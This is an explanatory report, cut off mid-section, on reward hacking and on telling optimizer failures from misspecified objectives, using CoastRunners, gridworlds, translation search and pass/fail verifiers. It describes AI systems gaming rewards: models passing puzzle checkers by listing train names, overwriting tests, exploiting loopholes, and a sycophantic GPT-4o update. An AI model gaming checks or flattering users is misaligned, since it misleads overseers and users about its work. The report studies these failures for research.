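# Why generic optimization fixes rarely correct a misspecified objective

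## Rewards, optimizers and what it means for an objective to be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and a training procedure called the optimizer adjusts the agent so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more common. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained an agent this way on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI used those points as the agent's reward.

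OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that settled in a lagoon and drove in circles over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally. The optimizer worked, but OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

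The result depended on the course as well as the scoring rule. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different positions or there had been no lagoon. A reward that is harmless on one course can therefore be badly wrong on another.

### Two rewards for one policy

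A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system chooses its actions or responses. The boat's policy takes in the state of the game and puts out steering commands; a language model's policy takes in a prompt and puts out a response. Each run of a policy produces a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their sum, often with later rewards counting for less:

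$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Chance enters into most runs, so researchers compare policies by their average return, written $J(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$.

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, and $J_R(\pi)$ is the policy's average return under that score. The true reward is the score that would measure what the designers want, and $J^*(\pi)$ is the policy's average return under it. Designers usually don't have the true reward during training. For the boat, $J_R$ counts targets. To define $J^*$, the designers would have to decide how finishing place, lap time and collisions trade off against each other, and a proxy is attractive partly because it lets them avoid that work.

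*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy reward gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. The proxy then ranks cleaning only the attic (1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (0), while the true reward ranks it below (1 to 2). If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it still ignores the kitchen, but the two rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders. An objective can therefore leave things out without doing damage. It is wrong in the damaging sense when it scores some behaviour available to the system above the behaviour the designers wanted.

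### Training by small steps

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers written $\theta$. Training samples some behaviour, scores it, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the average score, and repeats. With infinitely small steps and no noise, this becomes

$$\dot\theta = \nabla_\theta J_R(\theta), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \dot J_R = \lVert \nabla_\theta J_R(\theta) \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

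The proxy reward can only rise or stay the same, but the true reward can also fall because the equation does not include it. Real training is noisier, so Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" in a weaker sense, to mean a search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward but is not guaranteed to reach the best one.

An optimizer may not find the best solution. Suppose a driver improves her commute by changing one turn at a time, keeping each change only if it shortens the trip. She ends up with a route that no single change improves, which is a local optimum. The shortest route, the global optimum, may run along a motorway on the far side of town. But reaching it takes five new turns, and the trip only gets longer until she has made all five, so her method never finds it.

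Circling earns the boat more points than racing, so a more thorough search for points would not lead it out of the lagoon and onto the course. An observer could easily confuse this with the driver's case, in which the system is stuck in a rut and ought to explore more. Comparing the scores for circling and racing is the test that separates a failure of the optimizer from a failure of the objective.

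### Where the reward comes from in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward from people's judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert describes this score, the proxy reward, as at best correlated with how well the finished model performs in use.

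People's approval is open to gaming because people like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's early assessment was that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Several things changed at once, so the share of the blame that belongs to the clicks is uncertain. (The clicks also rate single responses instead of comparing two, though a taste for agreement would distort either kind of data.)

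A more recent case is easier to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had unintentionally favored those words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited, the reward tended to score responses containing them above responses to the same problem without them. OpenAI did not specify whether the reward was based on human ratings.

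Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. The check might compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. In the simplest version, it gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so $J_R$ is the probability of passing. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides passing responses into correct ones and "hacks", which pass without doing the intended task. A model that gives 60 percent correct responses and 10 percent hacks has $J_R = 0.7$, the same as a model that gives 30 percent correct responses and 40 percent hacks.

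Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found such hacks in logic puzzles about trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. The model reads descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound and some westbound, and must state a general rule, for instance that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. The checker tests only whether the answer assigns the right label to each listed train. Models of the GPT-5 family and the open model Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, sometimes just listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes the check without giving a general rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues class as models without RLVR training, never did this.

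Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show by itself that the reward was responsible. A training experiment by the same researchers gives much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of one base model and varied only the checker. Under the original checker, a gap between passing answers and genuine rules opened midway through training and kept widening. The second checker tested each answer on the same puzzle with the trains renamed, so that a list of names would fail. Under that checker, the gap stayed near zero.

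### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities recur in attempts to control this kind of training. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. For a policy that gives response $y$ the probability $\pi(y)$,

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y).$$

It is zero when the policy always gives the same response and largest when all responses are equally likely. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In language-model training the comparison is usually with the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before reinforcement learning:

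$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows fast when the new policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gave. Suppose only two responses, A and B, are possible. The values below use natural logarithms.

| Policy's probabilities (A / B) | Entropy | KL from a 50/50 reference | KL from a 90/10 reference |
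|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 10% / 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 1.758 |
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.105 |

A policy that chooses A nine times in ten has the same entropy as one that chooses B nine times in ten, because entropy doesn't depend on which response is better. Neither does KL divergence from a 50/50 reference. It equals 0.693 minus the entropy, so penalizing KL divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy. With a 90/10 reference that favours A, the KL penalty is large for moving to B and small for moving further towards A. That is desirable only if A was the better response to begin with.

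An entropy bonus is extra reward for keeping the policy's choices random. Researchers introduced it to stop a policy from settling on the first actions that happen to earn reward before it has tried others. A curiosity bonus is extra reward for reaching states that are new to the system or that it predicts badly. It helps in games such as Pokémon Red, where, as Dharna and colleagues note, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant reward. Dense rewards, which arrive at many steps of a task instead of only at its end, address a similar problem in the dungeon game NetHack, where complete victories are so rare that rewarding them alone gives the optimizer nothing to learn from. A KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, penalizes the policy for giving responses different probabilities than the reference policy does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*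 (2019) used it to keep the policy near the range where the reward model's scores were valid.

Unlike the other methods in that list, the KL penalty was partly a response to possible errors in the proxy itself, because the reward model might be wrong outside its valid range. Entropy bonuses, curiosity and dense rewards were meant to help the optimizer find high reward. The 2019 paper also counted the KL penalty as a kind of entropy bonus and relied on it to keep text coherent and on topic.

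### Reward hacking and generic fixes

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" in several senses. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi') < J^*(\pi).$$

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy and assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated on that policy's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy had. The term is also used more loosely for any model that cheats on a task given in its prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests its code should pass, whatever its training rewarded. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the prompt as a proxy for the user's intent and regards this failure as having the same structure as the one in training.

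Exploiting a training reward and cheating on a stated task may have the same structure, but their causes can differ. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives examples of each occurring without the other. A model can become sycophantic because its training reward favoured sycophancy, without cheating on any stated task. It can also learn to cheat from documents that describe cheating, with no faulty reward involved. The essay recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a training reward. This report follows that usage and defines reward hacking as behaviour that raises the proxy reward but leaves the true reward unchanged or lower. The definition includes "unchanged" to cover cases like a boat that learns to gain points but finishes no races before or after training, and so is no worse at racing.

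A generic fix is a change to training that someone can specify without knowing what the designers want from the task. An entropy bonus needs only the policy's own probabilities, and a curiosity bonus needs only a record of what the system has encountered so far. An engineer could add either to the boat's training without knowing that CoastRunners is a race. KL penalties and dense rewards are less clear-cut. A KL penalty requires someone to choose the reference policy, dense rewards require someone to decide which steps earn a reward, and either choice can bring in knowledge of the goal. Moya and colleagues similarly describe regularization, the family of methods that includes KL penalties, as constraining training with only the policy and the checker.

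If generic fixes could reliably correct an objective that rewards the wrong thing, engineers could use techniques they often already have in their training code, without working out what the reward left out. In 2016, OpenAI suggested a different kind of fix for the boat: letting the agent imitate human players, having people evaluate its runs, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. Each would have supplied the fact missing from the score, that people who play a racing game want to finish the race.

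## How to tell an optimization failure from an objective failure

When a trained system behaves badly, its developers can work on the optimizer or on the objective, and they can lose months by picking the wrong one. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a guide for engineering teams, describes a short test for choosing between them, called the optimization verification test. The developers take what the system did and something better that it could have done, and compute the objective for both. If the better behaviour scores higher, the optimizer failed to find it. If it doesn't, the objective is at fault, because even perfect optimization would not favour the better behaviour.

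### Ng's examples

A speech recognition system can score a candidate sentence by estimating the probability that the speaker said it. There are too many sentences to score them all, so it searches for one with a high score. Suppose someone says "I love machine learning" and the system prints "I love robots". The engineer scores both sentences. If the correct one scores higher, the search missed it and a wider search should help. If "I love robots" scores at least as high, the engineer should retrain the model that does the scoring.

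One error isn't enough to decide what a team should work on, so Ng runs the comparison on every error in a set of test examples and counts how many come from the search and how many from the scoring. If 95 percent come from the scoring, perfecting the search would remove only about 5 percent of the errors. The same procedure works for a system that translates Chinese into English, where the engineer compares the score of the system's wrong translation with the score of a correct one.

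Ng's reinforcement learning example is a helicopter that must land with its engine off. A reward function scores each flight. A crash might get −1,000, and a safe landing might get a positive score based on how smooth it was and how close it was to the target. The trained controller lands more roughly than a human pilot. If the pilot's flight gets the higher reward, the reward function ranks the two flights correctly, and the learning algorithm failed to find the better one. If the controller's flight gets an equal or higher reward, the reward function doesn't capture what makes a landing good.

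In his Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng puts another check before this one. The controller learns in a simulator, and the simulator may be wrong. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in the air, the engineer should repair the simulator. The comparison with the pilot is useful only if the controller also flies badly in simulation.

The better behaviour can also come from another algorithm, as in another version of the slides, which compares two spam filters. A filter based on logistic regression makes errors on 2 percent of legitimate mail, which is unacceptable. A support vector machine makes errors on only 0.01 percent of legitimate mail, though it misses more spam. The engineer would like to use logistic regression because it takes less computation to run, so she scores the support vector machine's parameters on the objective that logistic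 regression maximizes. If they score higher than the parameters that training found, training stopped short. If they score lower, the optimization worked but the objective is wrong.

### Three verdicts on a policy

We compare policies by their average returns. Let $\pi_{\text{int}}$ be a policy that behaves as the designers intend and $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ the one that training produced, and suppose that $\pi_{\text{int}}$ really is better, so that $J^*(\pi_{\text{int}}) > J^*(\pi_{\text{learn}})$. The proxy reward can then rank the two in three ways.

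| Proxy reward | Verdict | What a perfect optimizer would do with this pair |
|---|---|---|
| $J_R(\pi_{\text{int}}) > J_R(\pi_{\text{learn}})$ | Optimization failure | Choose the intended policy |
| $J_R(\pi_{\text{int}}) < J_R(\pi_{\text{learn}})$ | Objective failure | Choose the learned policy |
| $J_R(\pi_{\text{int}}) = J_R(\pi_{\text{learn}})$ | Indifferent objective | Choose either |

Ng gives only two verdicts and counts a tie as a fault in the objective, which is reasonable for an engineer deciding what to work on next. But a tie should be a separate category here, because the reward favours neither behaviour and the rest of training determines the outcome. A change unrelated to the goal may happen to produce the right behaviour. In an objective failure, the same change would have to outweigh a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

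Pass/fail rewards often produce ties, since a correct program and a hack that passes the same tests each get 1. The mix of the two can still change during training, because training reinforces responses that the model already produces, and the more common kind of passing response gets more reinforcement. Moya and colleagues derive a general condition for the hacks' share of passing responses, $q$, to grow. In the simplest case, with one correct response, one hack and one failing response, and a separate adjustable weight for each, the condition is $q > 1/2$. Under the same reward, the hacks' share therefore shrinks if it starts at 30 percent and grows if it starts at 60 percent.

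Two responses can tie on reward even when the objective favors the wrong policy. If honest attempts pass 70 percent of the time and a hack always passes, the honest policy has $J_R = 0.7$ and the hacking policy has $J_R = 1$. Engineers should therefore run the test on whole policies as well as single outputs.

The quality of the example matters too. Ng allows the human pilot to be good but not perfect. Suppose the reward function scores the controller's flight at 6, the pilot's better flight at 5 and a flawless landing at 9. It ranks the first two flights wrongly, but a stronger optimizer might still find the flawless landing. An objective-failure verdict based on a mediocre example therefore proves only that the reward function contains an error. Showing that a better optimizer wouldn't help requires knowing the highest score the intended behaviour can reach.

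### The Boat Race, worked by hand

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid worlds, each with a reward that the agent sees and a hidden "performance function" that measures what the designers want. One of them, Boat Race, is a simplified version of CoastRunners, small enough to apply the test by hand. Researchers still use it, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses it with language models.

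The track is a ring of eight tiles around a wall, which *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) draws like this:

```
# # # # #
# A > . #
# ^ # v #
# . < . #
# # # # #
```

The boat starts at A. It gets a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and a reward of -1 for every step. The designers want it to sail clockwise, so the performance function is clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion over a 100-step episode.

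A lap takes eight steps and enters four arrow tiles, so the proxy reward per step is

$$\frac{4 \times 3 - 8 \times 1}{8} = 0.5.$$

The boat can also enter the first arrow tile, step back to the corner and enter again. That cycle takes two steps and earns the 3 once, which gives

$$\frac{3 - 2 \times 1}{2} = 0.5.$$

In Boat Race, Leike and colleagues describe the loophole as earning the same reward as completing laps, so the objective gives no reason to prefer either behaviour. Each earns 50 in 100 steps, although an agent driving laps completes twelve and a half of them and one using the loophole makes no progress.

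Laps and the loophole earn the same reward at every step. Arrow tiles and plain tiles alternate round the track, so both behaviours earn +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, and they stay tied even if later rewards count for less. No other behaviour can earn more, because no two arrow tiles touch and the boat can earn the 3 on at most every second step. The two behaviours differ only in which way the boat moves from an arrow tile. Either move loses 1 and leads to a corner from which the boat can earn 3, on the next arrow tile if it went forward or on the same one if it went back.

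Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning agents on this reward, and both learned to go back and forth instead of completing the course. The arithmetic shows that they were already earning the maximum reward, so a better optimizer could not have raised it. It is less certain why both agents learned the loophole when completing the course would have earned the same reward. The loophole is probably easier to find by chance, since the agent has to learn the right move at one corner instead of four.

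*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the reward was responsible. Its policies learned to sail the loop after training on the true return. A policy trained on the proxy reward alone finds the exploit by itself.

Another world in the same set has an objective failure. An agent must water tomato plants, each of which has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step, and it earns reward for the number that look watered. If it walks into a bucket, it sees every plant as watered and collects the maximum reward for as long as it stays there. An agent that does the watering earns less because it can't keep every plant watered. The reward therefore favours the wrong behaviour, and both trained agents learned it.

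### Circling boats and local optima

The CoastRunners boat is an objective failure by this test, though people sometimes describe it as stuck in a local optimum. OpenAI made the stronger comparison, against the best score that ordinary racing can reach, and circling still scored higher.

Circling the three targets might still be a local optimum, since nobody showed that it gives the highest score the game allows. A lagoon with more points or a tighter circle could score higher. But a better optimizer would then have found one of those instead of heading for the finish line.

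*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) treats the two problems separately. It uses the boat as an example of bad reward design, and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for forward speed, as an example of a poor local optimum. In one run, the robot learned to move along on its back. Irpan guesses that it first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, and then that pushing hard into a backflip earned slightly more. Once it flipped over consistently, learning to slide along upside down was easier than learning to get up and run. Running upright would have earned more reward, so this is an optimization failure, and better exploration is the right kind of remedy.

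How clever or perverse a behaviour looks is a poor guide to whether the optimizer or the objective failed. One of Irpan's colleagues trained an agent to navigate a room, and the episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. The agent learned to leave as fast as possible, because it mostly lost reward by staying. Although this looks like a hack, it was an optimization failure if a successful crossing would have ended with a total above zero, since crossing would then have outscored leaving and the agent hadn't found it. Irpan says the story is second-hand, and he doesn't give the score needed to decide.

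Irpan judged in 2018 that poor local optima were much more common than reward hacking. He was writing about systems that often failed to learn even simple tasks, and a weak optimizer produces many optimization failures. We can infer little from his judgment about how common each failure is in systems that are better at finding high reward.

### When training adds a bonus to the reward

Many training methods maximize more than the proxy reward. If $B(\pi)$ is the average bonus that a policy earns and $\beta$ is its weight, the optimizer works on

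$$J_R(\pi) + \beta B(\pi).$$

When training adds a bonus or penalty to the original reward, the test needs two comparisons between the policies. Comparing their total scores shows whether the optimization succeeded, and comparing $J_R$ alone shows whether the original reward ranks the two policies correctly.

Suppose the intended policy earns a proxy reward of 10 and a bonus of 1, and the learned policy earns a proxy reward of 8 and a bonus of 5. With a bonus weight of $\beta = 1$, the totals are 11 and 13, so the optimizer found the better of the two policies by the score it was optimizing. The bonus favours the wrong policy. The totals tie at $\beta = 0.5$, and the intended policy scores higher at any smaller weight. An engineer who compared only the proxy rewards would diagnose an optimization failure and look for a stronger optimizer.

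Ng's slides sort possible repairs the same way. They list running more iterations and switching to a faster numerical method as repairs to the optimizer. They list changing the weight on a regularization term, which penalizes large parameter values, as a repair to the objective. Leike and colleagues adjusted a similar weight in practice, on the entropy bonus used to train one of their agents. Starting with a suitable weight and lowering it during training gave them a less random policy with higher returns.

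Adding a bonus therefore always changes the objective, even when it is meant to help the optimizer. Whether the change corrects an error in the original reward depends on whether the intended policy happens to earn more of the bonus.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The test assumes that the training reward distinguishes the two policies, but sometimes it doesn't. Suppose a boat trains on many courses with a reward that correctly specifies reaching the finish line, and every finish line has a red flag beside it. A policy that steers for the flag gets the same reward as one that steers for the line. If training produces the policy that steers for the flag, the boat will sail competently to the flag on a new course where the flag is somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. A policy trained on a correct reward learns to pursue something that coincided with the goal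 in training, and keeps pursuing it competently when the two no longer coincide.

None of the three verdicts fits. On the training courses, both policies have the same true and proxy rewards, so there is no failure to diagnose yet. On the new course, the reward correctly ranks the intended policy higher, so the verdict from the table would be "optimization failure". Yet the optimizer reached the top score on every course it had, and more training on those courses wouldn't teach the boat to tell the flag from the line. That takes courses where the two are apart, which will be included only by luck or if someone who knows that the line is what matters sees the need for them.

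An agent can also fail in a new situation without pursuing a different goal. Leike and colleagues trained agents to walk around a lava lake, then moved its edge by one cell. The reward was correct in both versions. After the change, the agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. They had lost their competence, whereas the boat in the example still sails competently to the wrong place. Ng's simulator check applies to both cases because it tests whether good scores in training carry over to the conditions of use.

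### Weak search in machine translation

A diagnosis of optimization failure shows only that the objective ranks one good output above one bad output, not that it ranks the good output above everything else the system could produce. Suppose a translation system prints a poor translation that scores −12, while a correct translation scores −10. The engineer diagnoses an optimization failure and improves the search. If some third output scores −8, the better search will find that one, and it may be worse than what the system printed before.

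Something like this happened in neural machine translation in the late 2010s. Systems gave each possible translation a probability, the product of the probabilities of its words, and looked for the most probable one with beam search. Beam search builds translations one word at a time and keeps only the best few partial translations at each step, for instance ten. It is fast but often misses the most probable translation.

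Machine translation researchers distinguish search errors from model errors. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines a search error as a failure to find the highest-scoring translation, and a model error as a case where the model gives a higher probability to a worse translation. These closely resemble optimization failure and objective failure, but a single sentence can have both. Beam search is crude, so it was natural to suspect that search errors caused most of the bad translations.

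In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that is guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation. Each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. The search is too slow for everyday use but fast enough for an experiment. They ran it on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German test set and measured quality with BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations.

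| Search method | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (keeps one candidate) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search (keeps ten) | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the translation with the highest probability was empty. Beam search missed the highest-probability translation more than half the time, and its output quality depended on these misses. Widening the beam from one candidate to ten removed some search errors and improved quality slightly, but removing all search errors made quality collapse because the search then returned the empty translations.

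A model can score an empty translation above a correct one because it multiplies the probabilities of the words in a translation. Twenty words with a probability of 0.7 each have a joint probability of about 0.0008, so a model that gives the empty translation a probability of 0.001 ranks it higher. Long sentences fared worst in the experiment, and for almost all of those above 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), the best-scoring translation was empty.

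Stahlberg and Byrne then tried simple repairs. When they excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many results fell just above that limit, so the bias towards short output remained. Dividing the score by the length of the translation worked much better, raising exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU on the part of the test set where they could run this comparison. That was still slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search. They concluded that dividing by length corrects the length without correcting the underlying model. A larger and better model ranked the empty translation first for 25.8 percent of sentences, which is an improvement but still a serious fault.

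Why did beam search work so well, if high probability wasn't what made a translation good? Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, answered by finding a different objective that beam search solves exactly. In the simplest case, with one candidate, the objective is

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \big(u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y')\big)^2,$$

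where $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ the translation and $u_t$ the surprisal of the word at step $t$, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability. The second term penalizes any word that is much less probable than the best available word at that step. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the best translation under this objective becomes the one that greedy search returns. An empty translation carries a heavy penalty, because stopping at the first step is a very surprising choice, even though it avoids the cost of all later words.

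Meister and colleagues connect the penalty to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In their experiments, translations with more even surprisal also had higher BLEU scores. On a sample of 1,000 sentences, widening ordinary beam search from five candidates to 500 lowered BLEU from 36.42 to 14.66. With their added terms, the loss was less than one point.

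This is partly a success for a generic fix. A preference for even surprisal contains nothing about what the source sentence means, and it helped because surprisal is more even in human writing than it was in the model's highest-scoring outputs. But Meister and colleagues also chose the weight $\lambda$ by checking translation quality on separate data. A team that picks its beam size by BLEU similarly uses human translations to decide how hard the system searches.

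Later research has kept the distinction and refined the measurements. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) extends exact search from the single best translation to a group of top-ranked ones, because one output per sentence gives a narrow view of a model's errors. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) still presents the link between beam search and evenly spread surprisal as a hypothesis.

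A similar problem appears in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a case in which the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with N and eventually falls, because the most extreme scores belong to wrong answers. If $d$ is the gap between the two averages and $s$ the gap between the two spreads (standard deviations), a rough estimate of the point where the best wrong answer catches up is

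$$N = e^{(d/s)^2/2}.$$

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with a spread of 1 against 1.25 for wrong answers. The correct answer then scores higher in about 73 percent of random pairings. An engineer who applied Ng's test to such pairs would usually diagnose an optimization failure and draw more samples. That would help at first, but the top wrong answers would catch up with the top correct ones at around 3,000 samples. If the spread for wrong answers were 1.5, the estimate would drop to about seven samples. The correct answer would still score higher in 71 percent of pairings, so the pairings give hardly any warning of how many samples can be drawn before wrong answers catch up.

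### The example of good behaviour

Ng's test requires someone to supply the better behaviour, or at least recognize it. The helicopter engineer has a pilot, Stahlberg and Byrne had human translations, and Leike and colleagues wrote the performance function themselves. The agent's own experience could not have replaced any of these. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth on one tile is a less valid way to earn reward than sailing round the track.

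Running this test takes much less knowledge than writing a correct reward function. Correctly ranking one pair of behaviours is enough to expose an error if the reward function ranks them the other way. A passenger, for example, can tell a smooth landing from a rough one without knowing how to write a reward function. The test can't be used when nobody can tell which of two behaviours is better, as when a program has a flaw that no reviewer notices.

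If the pilot's flight scores below the controller's, the engineer learns only that the reward function is wrong about landings. She still has to work out how to weigh a smooth descent against touching down in the right place.

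## Why a fix needs information about the intended goal

The helicopter engineer knows that her reward function is wrong but not how to correct it. A generic fix would spare her that work. She could add an entropy bonus or a KL penalty and hope that training produces better landings. A short argument explains why she can't rely on this:

1. A generic fix uses only the policy, the proxy reward and the training record.
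2. Different intended goals are compatible with the same policy, proxy reward and record.
3. A change that helps under one of these goals can hurt under another.
4. So no generic fix can guarantee an improvement.

Suppose a language model learns to write programs that sort a list of names, and the tests contain no repeated names. Program A keeps repeated names and program B drops them, but both pass. Someone counting votes wants A, while someone tidying a mailing list wants B. Either person could have written these tests, and training would have been identical. If an extra term in training makes the model write A more often and B less often, it helps the person counting votes and hurts the person tidying the mailing list.

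Premise 1 follows almost directly from the definition of a generic fix, but it doesn't cover cases where teams try a fix at several strengths and keep the one whose outputs they like best, as they often do. That choice adds information about the goal, as it did when translation researchers picked a beam size by comparing outputs with human translations.

Premise 3, and so the argument, holds only where the compatible goals require different results, as they do for repeated names. Nobody wants a sorting program that crashes on long lists, so a change that only made such crashes rarer would be safe for both customers.

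### What a pass/fail check leaves open

Moya and colleagues prove a version of this argument for RLVR. For each prompt $x$ and response $y$, their checker assigns a reward $R(x,y)$ of 1 or 0. The responses that get 1 form the accepted set. A second function, $c(x,y)$, which training never uses, is 1 for correct responses and 0 for hacks and rejected responses.

If the checker never rejects a correct response, then $c(x,y) \le R(x,y)$, where $c$ is whether the response is correct and $R$ is whether the checker accepts it. Any way of labelling the accepted responses "correct" or "hack" is then compatible with the checker. If it accepts ten responses to a prompt, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible labellings, from all correct to all hacks.

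The training record in their proofs includes every prompt, response and reward, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. It lacks only feedback about correctness from a source other than the checker, so better logging would not change the results.

In Proposition 4.1, on detecting hacks, two training runs start from the same parameters and use the same random numbers, but differ in which accepted responses are really correct. Both runs pick the same prompt, sample the same response, receive the same reward and make the same update, so their records match after one step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step. An alarm computed from the record therefore goes off in both runs or in neither, even if only one contains hacks, so its rate of catching hacks equals its rate of false alarms.

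Suppose the engineer learns from elsewhere that some accepted responses are hacks. Proposition 4.2 says that the record still can't tell her which ones. The proof starts with a labelling $c_1$ under which the policy produces both correct responses and hacks, and then swaps the labels:

$$c_2(x,y) = R(x,y) - c_1(x,y).$$

A second labelling leaves rejected responses at 0 and swaps "correct" and "hack" among the accepted ones. Both labellings contain hacks and produce the same record. Any guess about whether an accepted response is a hack is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so under at least one of them, guessing is no more accurate than a coin toss.

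A fix might not need to identify individual hacks, as long as it makes hacks rarer without making correct responses rarer. Moya and colleagues call this selective control. If $p_H$ is the probability of a hack and $p_G$ the probability of a correct response, it requires

$$\dot p_H < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \dot p_G \ge 0 \quad\text{whenever } p_H > 0.$$

The probability of a hack is a better measure here than hacks' share of accepted responses, because that share can fall while hacks become more common. If correct responses rise from 20 to 60 percent of all responses and hacks rise from 20 to 30 percent, hacks' share of accepted responses falls from a half to a third.

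Proposition 4.3 shows that selective control can't be guaranteed, again by swapping the labels. Suppose the accepted responses fall into two groups, one with 60 percent of the policy's probability and the other with 10 percent.

| Labelling | 60% group | 10% group | What selective control requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | Correct | Hacks | The 10% group shrinks and the 60% group doesn't |
| $c_2$ | Hacks | Correct | The 60% group shrinks and the 10% group doesn't |

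A fix that uses only the record makes the same update under both labellings. No update meets both requirements, so the fix fails under at least one labelling. Randomness doesn't help, because the same conflict arises for every outcome of the random choices.

The result still allows a fix to reduce hacks if the designers accept losing correct responses too, for instance by making the policy pass less often. A fix can also achieve selective control on a particular task, but it can't guarantee this under every labelling.

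The assumption that the checker never rejects a correct response is often false. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and finds that rule-based answer checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one of those studies, Xu and colleagues audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5 percent were correct. Dropping the assumption doesn't make generic fixes work, because it only adds possible labellings. This change matters more for the positive half of the work by Moya and colleagues, in which people audit some accepted responses for correctness and training uses the audits to reduce hacks.

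### Penalties that hold the policy back

Moya and colleagues apply the result to three kinds of regularization. A KL penalty limits the size of the policy's change but not its direction. Suppose training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, and let $p_0$ be the pass rate at the start. The KL divergence $D$ and the probability of a hack then satisfy

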